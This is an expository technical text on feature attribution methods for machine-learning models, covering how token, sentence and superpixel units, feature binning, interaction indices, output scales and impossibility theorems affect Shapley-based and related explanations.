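The direct SHAP scores did better than the summed ones in all 12 combinations, by 4 to 17 percentage points. The splitting rule predicts that the two will differ, but sampling error probably contributes too. The software used slightly more than 2,048 coalitions per text, which is more than the 1,024 possible for a ten-sentence review but a tiny fraction of those possible for its 232 words. The test also removes whole sentences, as the direct calculation does.

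Repeated runs support the idea that sampling plays a role. Zafar and colleagues computed each attribution ten times and measured how much the top quarter of features overlapped between runs. The overlap was higher for direct sentence scores than for token scores in all 12 combinations. For summed sentence scores, it was lower than for token scores in eight combinations and higher in only three. Presenting results by sentence does not make them stable if the calculation still uses hundreds of tokens.

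Scoring tokens instead of whole sentences can locate influential text more precisely. When Zafar and colleagues removed tokens from film reviews in order of their SHAP scores, BERT's predictions changed after they had removed an average of 15% of the text, compared with 61% when they removed whole sentences. Some of this difference may be due to how BERT responds to reviews with words missing throughout.

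They also asked people to label texts with the highest-scoring tokens or sentences highlighted. Accuracy on film reviews was 80% with tokens highlighted, 84% with sentences highlighted and 87% with no highlighting. The difference between tokens and sentences was not statistically significant by their threshold, either for the reviews or for the Wikipedia articles. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) let users choose the units themselves, and participants rated the resulting explanations as more useful than those of two automatic methods. These ratings are a reason to let readers adjust the units of an explanation, but they do not measure whether the scores match the model's behaviour.

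Scoring single tokens is useful when a reader wants the source of one name or number in a model's answer. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores each token of a source text by how much it helps to predict a token of the answer. Its value function searches a coalition of source tokens for the one whose preceding words most resemble the text before the answer token, and returns 1 if it matches the answer token. This avoids running the language model on partial texts. On a dataset that links key words in answers to source passages, the method found the right passage for 92.5% of examples with Llama-3, compared with 83.9% for a method based on the similarity of the model's internal states.

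Xiao and colleagues score a sentence by summing scores over the answer's tokens and then over the sentence's tokens. The first sum is justified because each answer token has its own value function and Shapley values are additive across value functions. This reasoning doesn't extend to the second sum, because the sentence's tokens are features of the same value function and the splitting rule applies to them.

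The summed scores still perform well by some measures. On 1,000 questions about Wikipedia pages, their top five sentences matched the labelled evidence about as well as those of ContextCite, which removes whole sentences and fits a linear model. A combined measure of precision and recall was 0.417 for the summed scores and 0.412 for ContextCite. On news summaries by Llama-3, removing the highest-scoring sentences lowered the log probability of the summary by 1.01 with the summed scores and by 1.38 with ContextCite, which has an advantage here because it is fitted to predict such drops. The two tests also measure different things, since a sentence can contain the right evidence without being the one the model relied on most.

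Other researchers average the token scores in a sentence instead of adding them, as *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does. Suppose a ten-token sentence has one token with a score of 6 and nine with 0, and a two-token sentence has scores of 1 and 1. The long sentence ranks first by sum, 6 to 2, but the short one ranks first by average, 1 to 0.6. Averaging corrects for length, but it dilutes the score of a decisive word, and the averages no longer add up to the difference in output. In the opening example, the first word's token scores average 3 and sum to 9, while the word scored as a whole gets 6.

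### Image regions

Methods that remove parts of an image usually work on *superpixels*, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, they compared LIME's highest-scoring patch with the area that people had marked as relevant. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.52 when LIME cut the images with its default method, Quickshift, and 0.98 with the best alternative.

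These figures depend more on the shapes of the patches than on the network. Schallner and colleagues tuned the alternatives to maximise the overlap, and tuning Quickshift in the same way raised its overlap from 0.52 to 0.89. A patch that closely fits a parasite can match the marked area almost perfectly, while a larger patch cannot, even if the network responds to the parasite in both cases.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested the regions against the model's output. Their network sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices, budgets and forms. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same image and measured how well the rankings of the regions agreed, with 1 meaning identical. They also masked a page and restored its regions in order of score, highest first. The insertion score is high if the probability of the predicted type rises early.

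| Regions | Agreement between runs | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.080 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.374 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.764 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.179 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 background grid | 0.615 | 0.266 |

Agreement mostly fell as the number of regions rose, because LIME had more coefficients to estimate from the same number of altered images. The plain grid produced the most stable rankings but a lower insertion score than the text boxes, so high agreement does not make an explanation better.

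The insertion scores are not strictly comparable between rows of the table because each row uses different altered images. Adding the background as a single region cut the score from 0.764 to 0.179, probably because the test then started with the background masked too. Part of that drop may therefore come from the change in the test rather than from a worse ranking.

The effect on a known shortcut is more convincing. Many documents in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier studies found that models lost accuracy when researchers covered the codes. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only five of these 15 and ranked about 39th on average in the other ten. Superpixels often merge a small code with the surrounding background or divide it among several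 patches, so an analyst looking for shortcuts could miss it.

*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that a little noise in an image can change the boundaries of its superpixels, which changes the explanation. Regions drawn with an expert's help gave better results for partly covered or noisy objects. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) concludes that segmentation and smoothing matter more for image explanations than the choice among methods that alter parts of the image. Comparisons of attribution methods for images should therefore use the same regions throughout.

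### Bins and categories in tables

A feature's score can depend on how someone chose to record its column in the table. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP score of magnitude 0.99. The researchers then sorted ages into 12 bins of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its bin. The model stayed the same, but the magnitude of age's score fell to 0.37 and age became the fifth most important feature.

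Binning a feature can change its score, as a small example with a linear model shows. Four loan applicants are aged 30, 40, 50 and 40, and the model multiplies age by a coefficient $\beta$. The average age is 40, so the 30-year-old's marginal score for age is $-10\beta$. Suppose we put everyone under 50 in one bin, replace their ages with the bin's median of 40, and leave the 50-year-old in another bin. The recorded ages become 40, 40, 50 and 40, with an average of 42.5, and the same applicant's score becomes $-2.5\beta$.

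Binning changes the ages of both the applicant and the comparison group. The model now receives an age of 40 for a 30-year-old, so the scores divide up the output for a slightly different applicant. Hwang and colleagues check that the scores still imply the original decision, but two applicants can receive the same decision for different reasons. A rejected 30-year-old needs scores calculated from the age the model used in the original decision.

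In other experiments, Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each set of bins. The rank of age shifted by as much as 20 places for some people. When age had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places. On average, age became more important as the number of bins increased. These shifts may reflect differences in how the new models use age as well as the change in bins. The original table has only eight columns, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts encoded categories separately.

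Merging categories can have an even larger effect. When Hwang and colleagues combined White and Black people into one category in data on public health insurance, the importance of race fell almost to zero. Once two groups share a category, the column's score cannot reflect differences in how the model treats them. A model trained on the merged data may still treat the groups differently if other columns are correlated with race, so a near-zero score for the merged column is weak evidence that race does not affect the model's decisions.

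One-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, causes a further problem. Hwang and colleagues estimate the total effect of race by adding up the scores of its columns. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a common misconception that this sum recovers the Shapley value of the original feature, and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) also rejects summing the scores as generally wrong.

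Suppose a model adds 12 to a patient's risk if the patient smokes and has worked with asbestos, and the baseline is a non-smoker who has never worked with asbestos. With one column for smoking, smoking and asbestos score 6 each. Suppose that column is then split into two, "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no". A model might add the 12 only if "yes" is 1, "no" is 0 and the patient has worked with asbestos. Each column then scores 4, so smoking totals 8. Another model might add the 12 whenever "yes" is 1 and the patient has worked with asbestos, regardless of "no", which gives smoking a total of 6. The two models differ only on impossible records, such as a patient recorded as both a smoker and a non-smoker.

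Both papers avoid the problem by treating the encoded columns as a group, and the 2023 paper recommends the Owen value for this. With the two smoking columns in one group, smoking and asbestos each score 6 in both models. Smoking's score is split between its two columns as 3 and 3 in the first model and as 6 and 0 in the second.

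## How effects that several features produce together are divided

In the smoking example, smoking and asbestos each score 6 when the model adds 12 only for a patient with both exposures. If the model instead added 12 for one or both exposures, a patient with both would still get scores of 6 and 6. Yet deleting smoking from this patient's record would lower the predicted risk by 12 in the first model and leave it unchanged in the second.

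### Different rules with the same scores

The table compares three rules for the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The joint effect is the output minus the solo effects.

| Rule | Output with neither, one and both features | Solo effect of each | Joint effect | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | +1 | 1/2 |
| Either enough (OR) | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
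| Each adds half | 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The two features have identical roles under every rule, so any method that treats them equally and satisfies completeness must give each 1/2. Switching from Shapley values to another such method therefore doesn't help, because the information is lost when the analyst reports one score per feature.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes such cases by measuring two effects for each feature. The standalone effect is the change in output when the feature's value is put into a background case. The in-context effect is the change when a background value replaces the feature's value in the actual input. The standalone and in-context effects are 0 and 1 under AND, 1 and 0 under OR, and 1/2 and 1/2 under the additive rule. With two features and a single baseline, the Shapley value is the average of the two effects,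 so it is 1/2 under all three rules.

Oh used these measurements to label features, for example as amplified or made redundant by the other features. In random forests trained on four real datasets, 45% to 57% of the pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. Oh kept only labels that were stable when the background cases were resampled, and dropped features with no relevant effect, which left 812 of 3,360 entries. The percentages therefore cover only clear cases and may not hold for all features.

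### How the baseline changes the type of joint effect

Whether features look complementary or redundant also depends on the baseline. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant has both a steady income and a clean credit record. The table applies this AND rule to three comparisons.

| Baseline | Input | Solo effects | Joint effect | Shapley values | Role of the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
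| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0, 0 | +1 | 1/2, 1/2 | Approval requires both |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1, −1 | +1 | −1/2, −1/2 | Either causes rejection |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | +1, 0 | −1 | 1/2, −1/2 | Losing the clean record blocks the benefit of income |

The middle row compares a rejected applicant who has neither qualification with someone who has both. The bank's rule is the same AND rule as in the top row, but here the two changes are redundant. Losing either qualification takes the output from 1 to 0, and losing the other as well makes no difference.

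For any function of two binary features, the joint effect is

$$I(\{1,2\}) = c\,(x_1 - x'_1)(x_2 - x'_2), \qquad c = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The function determines $c$, which is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. The two brackets depend on the comparison. Reversing only one of the two changes flips the sign of the joint effect, while reversing both keeps it the same.

A positive joint effect does not always indicate synergy. The joint effect is +1 in both the top and middle rows, but only the top row is synergy. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which estimates joint effects with a simplified copy of the model, follows the common reading that a positive interaction between two features indicates synergy and a negative one indicates redundancy. It is safer to compare the joint effect with the solo effects. Two features are redundant if their solo effects have the same sign and the joint effect has the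 opposite one. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) read the signs this way for a model of Boston house prices. For houses with a below-average predicted price, the main effects were negative and the pairwise effects were positive, so they concluded that most of the features were substitutes.

When the baseline is a distribution, even this reading needs the numbers for both features. Oh gives an example with two independent features that are each equally likely to be high or low. The joint effect is −0.25 for an OR model with both features high. It is also −0.25 for an AND model with the first feature high and the second low, where the low second feature keeps the first from having any effect. The first feature's solo effect (+0.25) and Shapley value (0.125) are also the same in both cases. The cases differ in the second feature's solo effect,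 which is +0.25 under OR and −0.25 under AND.

### Methods for reporting joint effects

With three or more features, most methods report scores only for single features and pairs, so they must divide the effects of larger sets among those scores. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets its four conditions for single features, but Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that many rules meet the same conditions when they are extended to sets of features. Each method adds a further condition to select one rule.

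A function based on an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues shows the consequences:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 6\,x_1 x_2 x_3$$

With a baseline of (0, 0, 0) and an input of (1, 1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 9. Each feature has a solo effect of 1, no pair has a joint effect, and all three together have a joint effect of 6. Shapley values divide this joint effect equally, so each feature receives 1 + 6/3 = 3.

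The *Shapley interaction index* of a set $S$ adds up the effects of all sets that contain it, with smaller weights for larger sets:

$$\mathrm{SI}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{I(T)}{|T| - |S| + 1}$$

For a pair, this equals the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. In the example, these values are 4 and 1, so each pair scores 3. The method gives up completeness, because the three Shapley values already add up to 9 and the pairs add another 9. One repair is to subtract half of each pair's score from the Shapley values of its two members. This leaves every feature with a main effect of 3 − 3/2 − 3/2 = 0, although each adds 1 by itself. If the coefficient of the product is $c$ instead of 6, the main effect is $1 - c/6$, which is negative for $c$ above 6. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print $1 - c/3$, but their own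 formula gives $1 - c/6$.)

Their alternative, the *Shapley–Taylor index*, restores completeness. The analyst chooses the largest set size $k$ to report. Smaller sets keep exactly their own effects, and every effect of a larger set is split equally among its subsets of size $k$:

$$\mathrm{ST}(S) = \begin{cases} I(S) & \text{if } |S| < k \\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T \supseteq S} I(T) \Big/ \tbinom{|T|}{k} & \text{if } |S| = k \end{cases}$$

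With $k = 2$, each feature scores 1 and each pair scores 2, a third of the 6. The drawback is that a feature's own score covers only its effect when it is added to the baseline by itself. The pair scores also mix pairwise effects with the effects of larger sets, so every pair in the example scores 2 although no pair has an effect of its own.

*Faith-Shap* treats the scores as a simplified model of $v$ and chooses them to fit as well as possible. It minimises

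$$\sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subsetneq N} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} \Bigl( v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{\substack{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S \\ |T| \le k}} E(T) \Bigr)^2$$

where $E(T)$ is the score of set $T$, and the scores must add up exactly to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. With $k = 1$, the solution is the ordinary Shapley value. With $k = 2$, the example gives 0 to each feature and 3 to each pair. These scores predict an output of 0 for one feature and 3 for two, when the true outputs are 1 and 2. The Shapley–Taylor scores predict 1 and 4. Faith-Shap has half the squared error, but its score for a single feature no longer says what that feature does alone.

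*Archipelago*, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) introduced in *How does this interaction affect me?*, scores a whole group of features by placing it in the baseline. *H-Sets* (2026), which uses it for comparison, gives the formula, where $x_S$ means that the group $S$ has its input values and the rest have baseline values:

$$\phi(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}) - f(x') = v(S) - v(\emptyset)$$

The formula includes the features' solo effects in the group's score. In the three-feature example, the group of all three scores 9. If the analyst groups only the first two, they score 2, the third feature scores 1, and the remaining 6 is left out of the scores. The scores are complete if no joint effect involves features from different groups, so Archipelago includes a separate procedure to search for suitable groups.

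*Integrated Hessians*, from Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend integrated gradients to pairs. The method applies integrated gradients to a feature's own integrated gradient, which gives for two different features

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

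The second derivative is the rate at which one feature's gradient changes as the other feature changes. For the first two features in the example it is $6x_3$, or $6\alpha\beta$ on the line, so the integral is 6/9 = 2/3. Each pair appears twice, as $\Gamma_{ij}$ and $\Gamma_{ji}$, for a total of 4/3. The rest of each feature's integrated gradient of 3, which is 5/3, remains in that feature's own score. The method needs a smooth model, and it leaves part of every joint effect in the individual features' scores. For $f = x_1 x_2$, which is pure interaction, it assigns only half of the effect to the pair and a quarter to each feature.

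| Method | Each feature | Each pair | All three | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every joint effect | 1 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Shapley values | 3 | – | – | 9 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 1 | 2 | – | 9 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 0 | 3 | – | 9 |
| Archipelago | 1 | 2 | 9 | Depends on the grouping |
| Integrated Hessians | 5/3 | 4/3 | – | 9 |

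The methods can also differ in whether they show any pairwise interactions in a model. Suppose a model takes a majority vote, so its output is 1 if at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. Shapley–Taylor gives 0 to each feature and 1/3 to each pair, which suggests that the output comes entirely from interactions. Faith-Shap gives 1/3 to each feature and 0 to each pair, as if the features acted separately. The Shapley interaction index is also 0 for each pair, because it averages the pair's effect when the third feature is absent (+1) and when it is present (−1). Dhamdhere and colleagues find this zero unexpected, since a majority forms at exactly two features.

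Tsai and colleagues argue against Shapley–Taylor with an example in which eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the output, and friction between each pair subtracts 0.2. One person alone produces 0, and all eleven produce 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0, so when Shapley–Taylor is computed up to pairs, every score is 0, even though a team of five produces 3. Faith-Shap gives about 0.95 to each person and −0.19 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the example. Faith-Shap is the better summary for an analyst who wants to predict the output on partial inputs. Shapley–Taylor is better for one who wants to know what a feature does by itself, because it reports the solo effect.

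### Listing every joint effect

An analyst can avoid these compromises by listing every joint effect. The list is exact, because the output on any coalition is the baseline output plus the effects of all the coalition's non-empty subsets. But the list has an entry for every non-empty set of features, so $n$ features require $2^n - 1$ entries, or about $10^{30}$ for a hundred features.

Most of these effects may be zero, but how many are zero depends on the form the analyst writes them in. An AND rule over ten features has one nonzero joint effect, equal to +1. An OR rule over ten features has 1,023 nonzero effects, each +1 or −1, because each larger set corrects the overcounting by smaller ones. Zheng and colleagues add OR effects, which measure what happens as features are removed from the full input. An OR effect is therefore an AND effect with the baseline and the input exchanged, apart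 from its sign, and the ten-feature OR rule needs only one OR effect.

Another way to shorten the list is to study only a few features. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this for a model that scores film reviews, using integrated gradients to select the most influential words and then computing Shapley–Taylor scores among those. For a review saying that whodunit fans "won't be disappointed", an interaction that captures the negation accounted for 0.778 of the total change in output. However, selecting words this way can miss interactions. In "not bad", the integrated gradient of "bad" is 0, so the selection could drop the word before the search for interactions begins.

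### Sparse methods for language models

Newer methods search for the few large effects without checking every set. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reached about 1,000 features, where earlier software for interactions stopped at about 20. They write the value function as a sum of Fourier terms:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

The term $F(T)$ is added if the coalition $S$ contains an even number of the features in $T$, and subtracted if it contains an odd number. SPEX assumes that only a few of these terms are large. It runs the language model on masked versions of the text, with masks designed to combine many terms into each sum while leaving most sums with at most one large term. It then shifts the masks. Each shift either flips a term's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which features the term contains, so the pattern of flips identifies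 those features. The decoding uses an error-correcting code like those used to recover messages sent over noisy channels.

On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX's formula reproduced the model's outputs on randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods with one score per feature. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", those methods gave positive scores to "never" and to "fails", while SPEX attributed the positive effect to the pair. On a question with 128 sentences of source text, the strongest three-sentence effect SPEX found was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

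SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features, which takes a lot of compute with a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of runs by a factor of about ten. It runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains a set of decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. Across four datasets, the Fourier formula was roughly 15% to 25% more accurate than a linear model with one coefficient per feature. The paper's settings still imply between 4,096 and 16,384 runs for a review of 256 words.

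The trees work well because large Fourier terms tend to come with large terms for their subsets. When Butler and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the sets behind the largest terms, on average more than 80% of the smaller sets were also on the list of largest terms. They describe this as a hierarchy in how language models combine features, but it may partly reflect the Fourier form itself. A model that responds only when three words are all present has a single joint effect but eight Fourier terms of equal size, one for every subset of the three words. Such a model would look perfectly hierarchical, although no single word or pair has any effect on its own.

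The trees do worse when the hierarchy is missing, as Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations. A likely example is a rule that responds when exactly one of two features is present. It has a Fourier term for the pair but none for either feature alone, so splitting on either one first does little to improve a tree's fit.

Once the Fourier terms are known, simple formulas convert them into Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor scores, Faith-Shap scores or joint effects, so the analyst can compare several indices without running the model again. The conversion to joint effects is

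$$I(T) = (-2)^{|T|} \sum_{S \supseteq T} F(S)$$

For a set of five features, the factor in front has a magnitude of 32, so it magnifies errors in the Fourier terms 32 times. A formula that predicts the model's outputs well can therefore still give unreliable joint effects for large sets. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier form partly to avoid this magnification during the search.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) improved the method again in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. Their method, ProxySHAP, also trains trees on masked inputs, but it computes the chosen index directly from the trees and can then estimate a correction for their errors. In tests on 54 datasets, it generally had lower error than ProxySPEX, and it scaled beyond 1,000 features. The correction helped mainly with fewer than 30 features, and in larger problems it could add more noise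 than it removed. Thies and colleagues listed all coalitions only for problems of up to 25 features. In many larger problems, the explained model was itself made of trees, which allows exact answers but may favour a tree-based method. ProxySHAP also did well on other kinds of model, including language and vision networks.

These studies mostly measure accuracy on inputs with a random half of the features missing. Such inputs are usually off-distribution, and a formula that fits them may reflect little of how the model behaves near the full text. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP scores predicted the outputs for these inputs less accurately than a constant would have. This is a weakness only if someone wants to predict outputs for heavily masked texts, which completeness and the other Shapley conditions don't require.

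### The output scale as a further choice

A joint effect can appear or disappear when the analyst changes the scale of the output. Suppose a diagnostic model's log odds are −3 with no clues, and each of two clues adds 5. The log odds are then 2 with one clue and 7 with both, so the joint effect is 7 − 2 − 2 − 3 = 0. The table shows the same outputs as probabilities and as yes-or-no decisions at two thresholds.

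| Output explained | No clues | Either clue alone | Both clues | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | −3 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.047 | 0.881 | 0.999 | −0.72 |
| Decision to treat above 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Decision to treat above 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The clues contribute independently to the log odds, but they are largely redundant in probability because one clue alone brings the probability close to 1. A doctor who treats when the probability is above 0.5 needs only one of the clues (an OR rule), while a doctor who treats only above 0.95 needs all of them (an AND rule).

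The joint effect in probability also depends on the starting point. If the log odds start at −7, the probabilities with neither clue, one clue and both clues are 0.001, 0.119 and 0.953, and the joint effect is +0.72. The same clues, with the same weight, then look complementary. If the log odds start at −5, the joint effect is exactly zero. On the probability scale, an analyst can therefore change the joint effect from redundancy to synergy by choosing a baseline at which the model gives a positive diagnosis a lower probability.

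Studies of joint effects measure them on different scales. Kang and colleagues use the model's raw score for sentiment. Oh uses probabilities for classification, so features may seem redundant just because the model is confident. *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026) fits a model whose coefficients are interaction indices that add up in log odds, but describes them as contributions to the probability of disease. As the table shows, a coefficient of zero for a pair of symptoms would not mean that the symptoms contribute independently to the probability.

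The scale also affects how well sparse methods can work. A model that adds up the contributions of 300 words in log odds has 300 effects on that scale. On the probability scale, almost every set of those words has a joint effect, though most are tiny.

The joint effect of −0.72 correctly describes the probabilities, even though it vanishes on another scale. In practice, removing one of the two clues lowers the probability only from 0.999 to 0.881. The general statement that the clues "interact", however, depends on the scale used.

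Some joint effects remain on every scale that keeps the outputs in the same order. In the "not bad" example, "not" lowers the output by itself but raises it next to "bad". Without a joint effect, "not" would change the output by the same amount both times, and no order-preserving scale can make a fall equal to a rise. The same argument applies to AND and OR, where a feature changes the output in one context but not the other. For a single pair of features, a suitable scale can remove the joint effect exactly when each feature moves the output in the same direction with and without the other. A reversal like the one in "not bad" therefore depends only on the model's input-output function, but the size of a joint effect, and sometimes its sign, also depends on the scale.

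How a model computes its output can be a reason to prefer one scale. A logistic regression adds up the clues in log odds and converts the total to a probability as its last step, so a log-odds description, which has no joint effect, matches the calculation. A lookup table with the same four probabilities does no addition, but its outputs, and therefore its attributions, match the regression's on every scale.

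## What attributions reveal about how the model responds to changed inputs

Raising a feature that has a positive Shapley value or integrated gradients score can lower the model's output, and a feature with a score of zero can still matter, even when the model has only one feature. Users often assume otherwise because they expect methods that depend only on a model's input-output function to show how the output would change if the input did.

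### A counterexample with one feature

The model $f(x) = 4x - 3x^2$ outputs 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so any method that satisfies completeness gives $x$ a score of +1. But the slope, $4 - 6x$, is −2 at the input. Raising $x$ to 1.1 lowers the output to 0.77, and lowering it to 0.9 raises the output to 1.17. The output rises until $x$ reaches 2/3 and then falls, but the score measures only the net change from baseline to input.

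At an input of 4/3 the output has returned to 0, so the score is 0, although the slope there is −4. With several features, averaging can also produce a score of zero. This happened for "bad" in "not bad", even though deleting the word changes the output.

*The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment in clinical trials* describes Trial Pathfinder, a system that uses Shapley values to find eligibility criteria that a cancer trial could relax. It calculates each criterion's average effect on the hazard ratio (a comparison of two groups' death rates) over all combinations of criteria. Even if a criterion's average effect is near zero, dropping it from the full list could still change the ratio. To find out, researchers have to recalculate the ratio without that criterion.

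The sign of a score can also depend on the other people in the data. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the model $x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person with $x_2 = 4$, where the two features are independent. If $x_2$ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the data, the average of $x_2^2$ is 13 and the person's score for $x_2$ is −16 + 13 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the score is +12. The slope at $x_2 = 4$ is −8 in both cases, so the person can raise the output by lowering $x_2$, whatever the score.

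Even in a linear model, the sign of a feature's marginal score doesn't by itself determine the sign of its coefficient. A positive score implies a positive coefficient for someone above the feature's average and a negative coefficient for someone below it.

### Scores that rise while the output falls

Analysts often plot a feature's scores for many people against the feature's value, and take a rising plot to mean that the model's output rises with the feature. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead a doctor who uses a model of heart disease. Across one patient and the 50 most similar patients, the SHAP score for age rose with age. But when the researchers changed only that patient's age and reran the model, the predicted risk fell.

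A model with two features and a baseline of (0, 0) reproduces the effect:

$$f(a, b) = 3a - 4ab$$

Feature $a$ has a solo effect of $3a$, and the two features share the joint effect of $-4ab$ equally. The results below hold $b$ at 1.

| Value of $a$ | Output | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The score of $a$ rises steadily while the output falls, because half of the joint effect goes to $b$. Integrated gradients give the same numbers. A plot of one feature's scores doesn't show how the other scores change when that feature changes.

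The plot is reliable if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Few models are additive everywhere, but Günther and colleagues point out that a model may be nearly additive among similar cases. Within such a group, they measure the variance of each feature's score among cases with the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each of $d$ features, some additive model approximates the original within the group with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$.

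They also propose a direct check. For every patient in the region, they vary the age, record the change in the prediction, and draw the largest and smallest changes as a band around the plot. The doctor can read the plot as the model's response to age if the band is narrow, but not if it is wide. The band comes from running the model on changed inputs, so the doctor doesn't need the scores to see how the model responds to age.

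### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) turn such counterexamples into a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near the input $x$, such as whether raising a certain feature slightly would raise the output. The user sees the attribution $\Phi(f, x)$ and answers "yes" with probability $h(\Phi(f, x))$.

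Let $F_1$ be the set of models for which "yes" is correct, and $F_0$ the set for which "no" is correct. Two numbers measure the quality of the test:

$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\Phi(f, x)) \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in F_0} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f, x))\bigr]$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of a correct "yes", and specificity is the guaranteed probability of a correct "no". The symbol "inf" means the lowest value over all models in the set. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "yes" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$. These add up to 1, compared with 2 for a perfect test.

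The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score comes from its own function. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values meet both conditions. The theorem then needs two assumptions:

- The baseline puts some weight on values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns.
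- The class of possible models is rich enough that a model can change outside the neighbourhood while staying the same inside it. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere.

Under these assumptions, every test satisfies

$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) + \mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1$$

No rule for reading the scores, however clever, can therefore guarantee better results than random guessing.

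Three models, each with one feature, show why. The baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the question is how each model responds when the input changes by at most 0.5.

| Model | Formula below 0.5 | Formula from 0.5 up | Output at 1 | Score | Change in output if $x$ rises to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | $x$ | 1 | +1 | +0.2 |
| B | $3x$ | $2 - x$ | 1 | +1 | −0.2 |
| C | $2x$ | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

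A user who sees a score of +1 must give the same answer for all three models. If the user answers "yes" with probability $q$, the sensitivity is at most $q$ because of model A, and the specificity is at most $1 - q$ because of model B, so their sum is at most 1. Knowing the output as well would not help, since it is 1 in each case.

The proof shows that such pairs exist for any attribution. It starts with a model that has the opposite behaviour near the input, such as $2 - x$ everywhere. This model's output is 2 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so its score is −1 instead of +1. The proof then adds a correction that is zero in the neighbourhood and depends only on this feature. By completeness and linearity, the correction changes the feature's score by minus the correction's average over the baseline and does not change the other scores. Because the baseline has weight outside the neighbourhood,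 the correction can be scaled to produce any change in the score. In this example, the correction is $4x - 2$ below 0.5 and zero elsewhere. It equals −2 at the baseline, which raises the score to +1 and turns $2 - x$ into model B.

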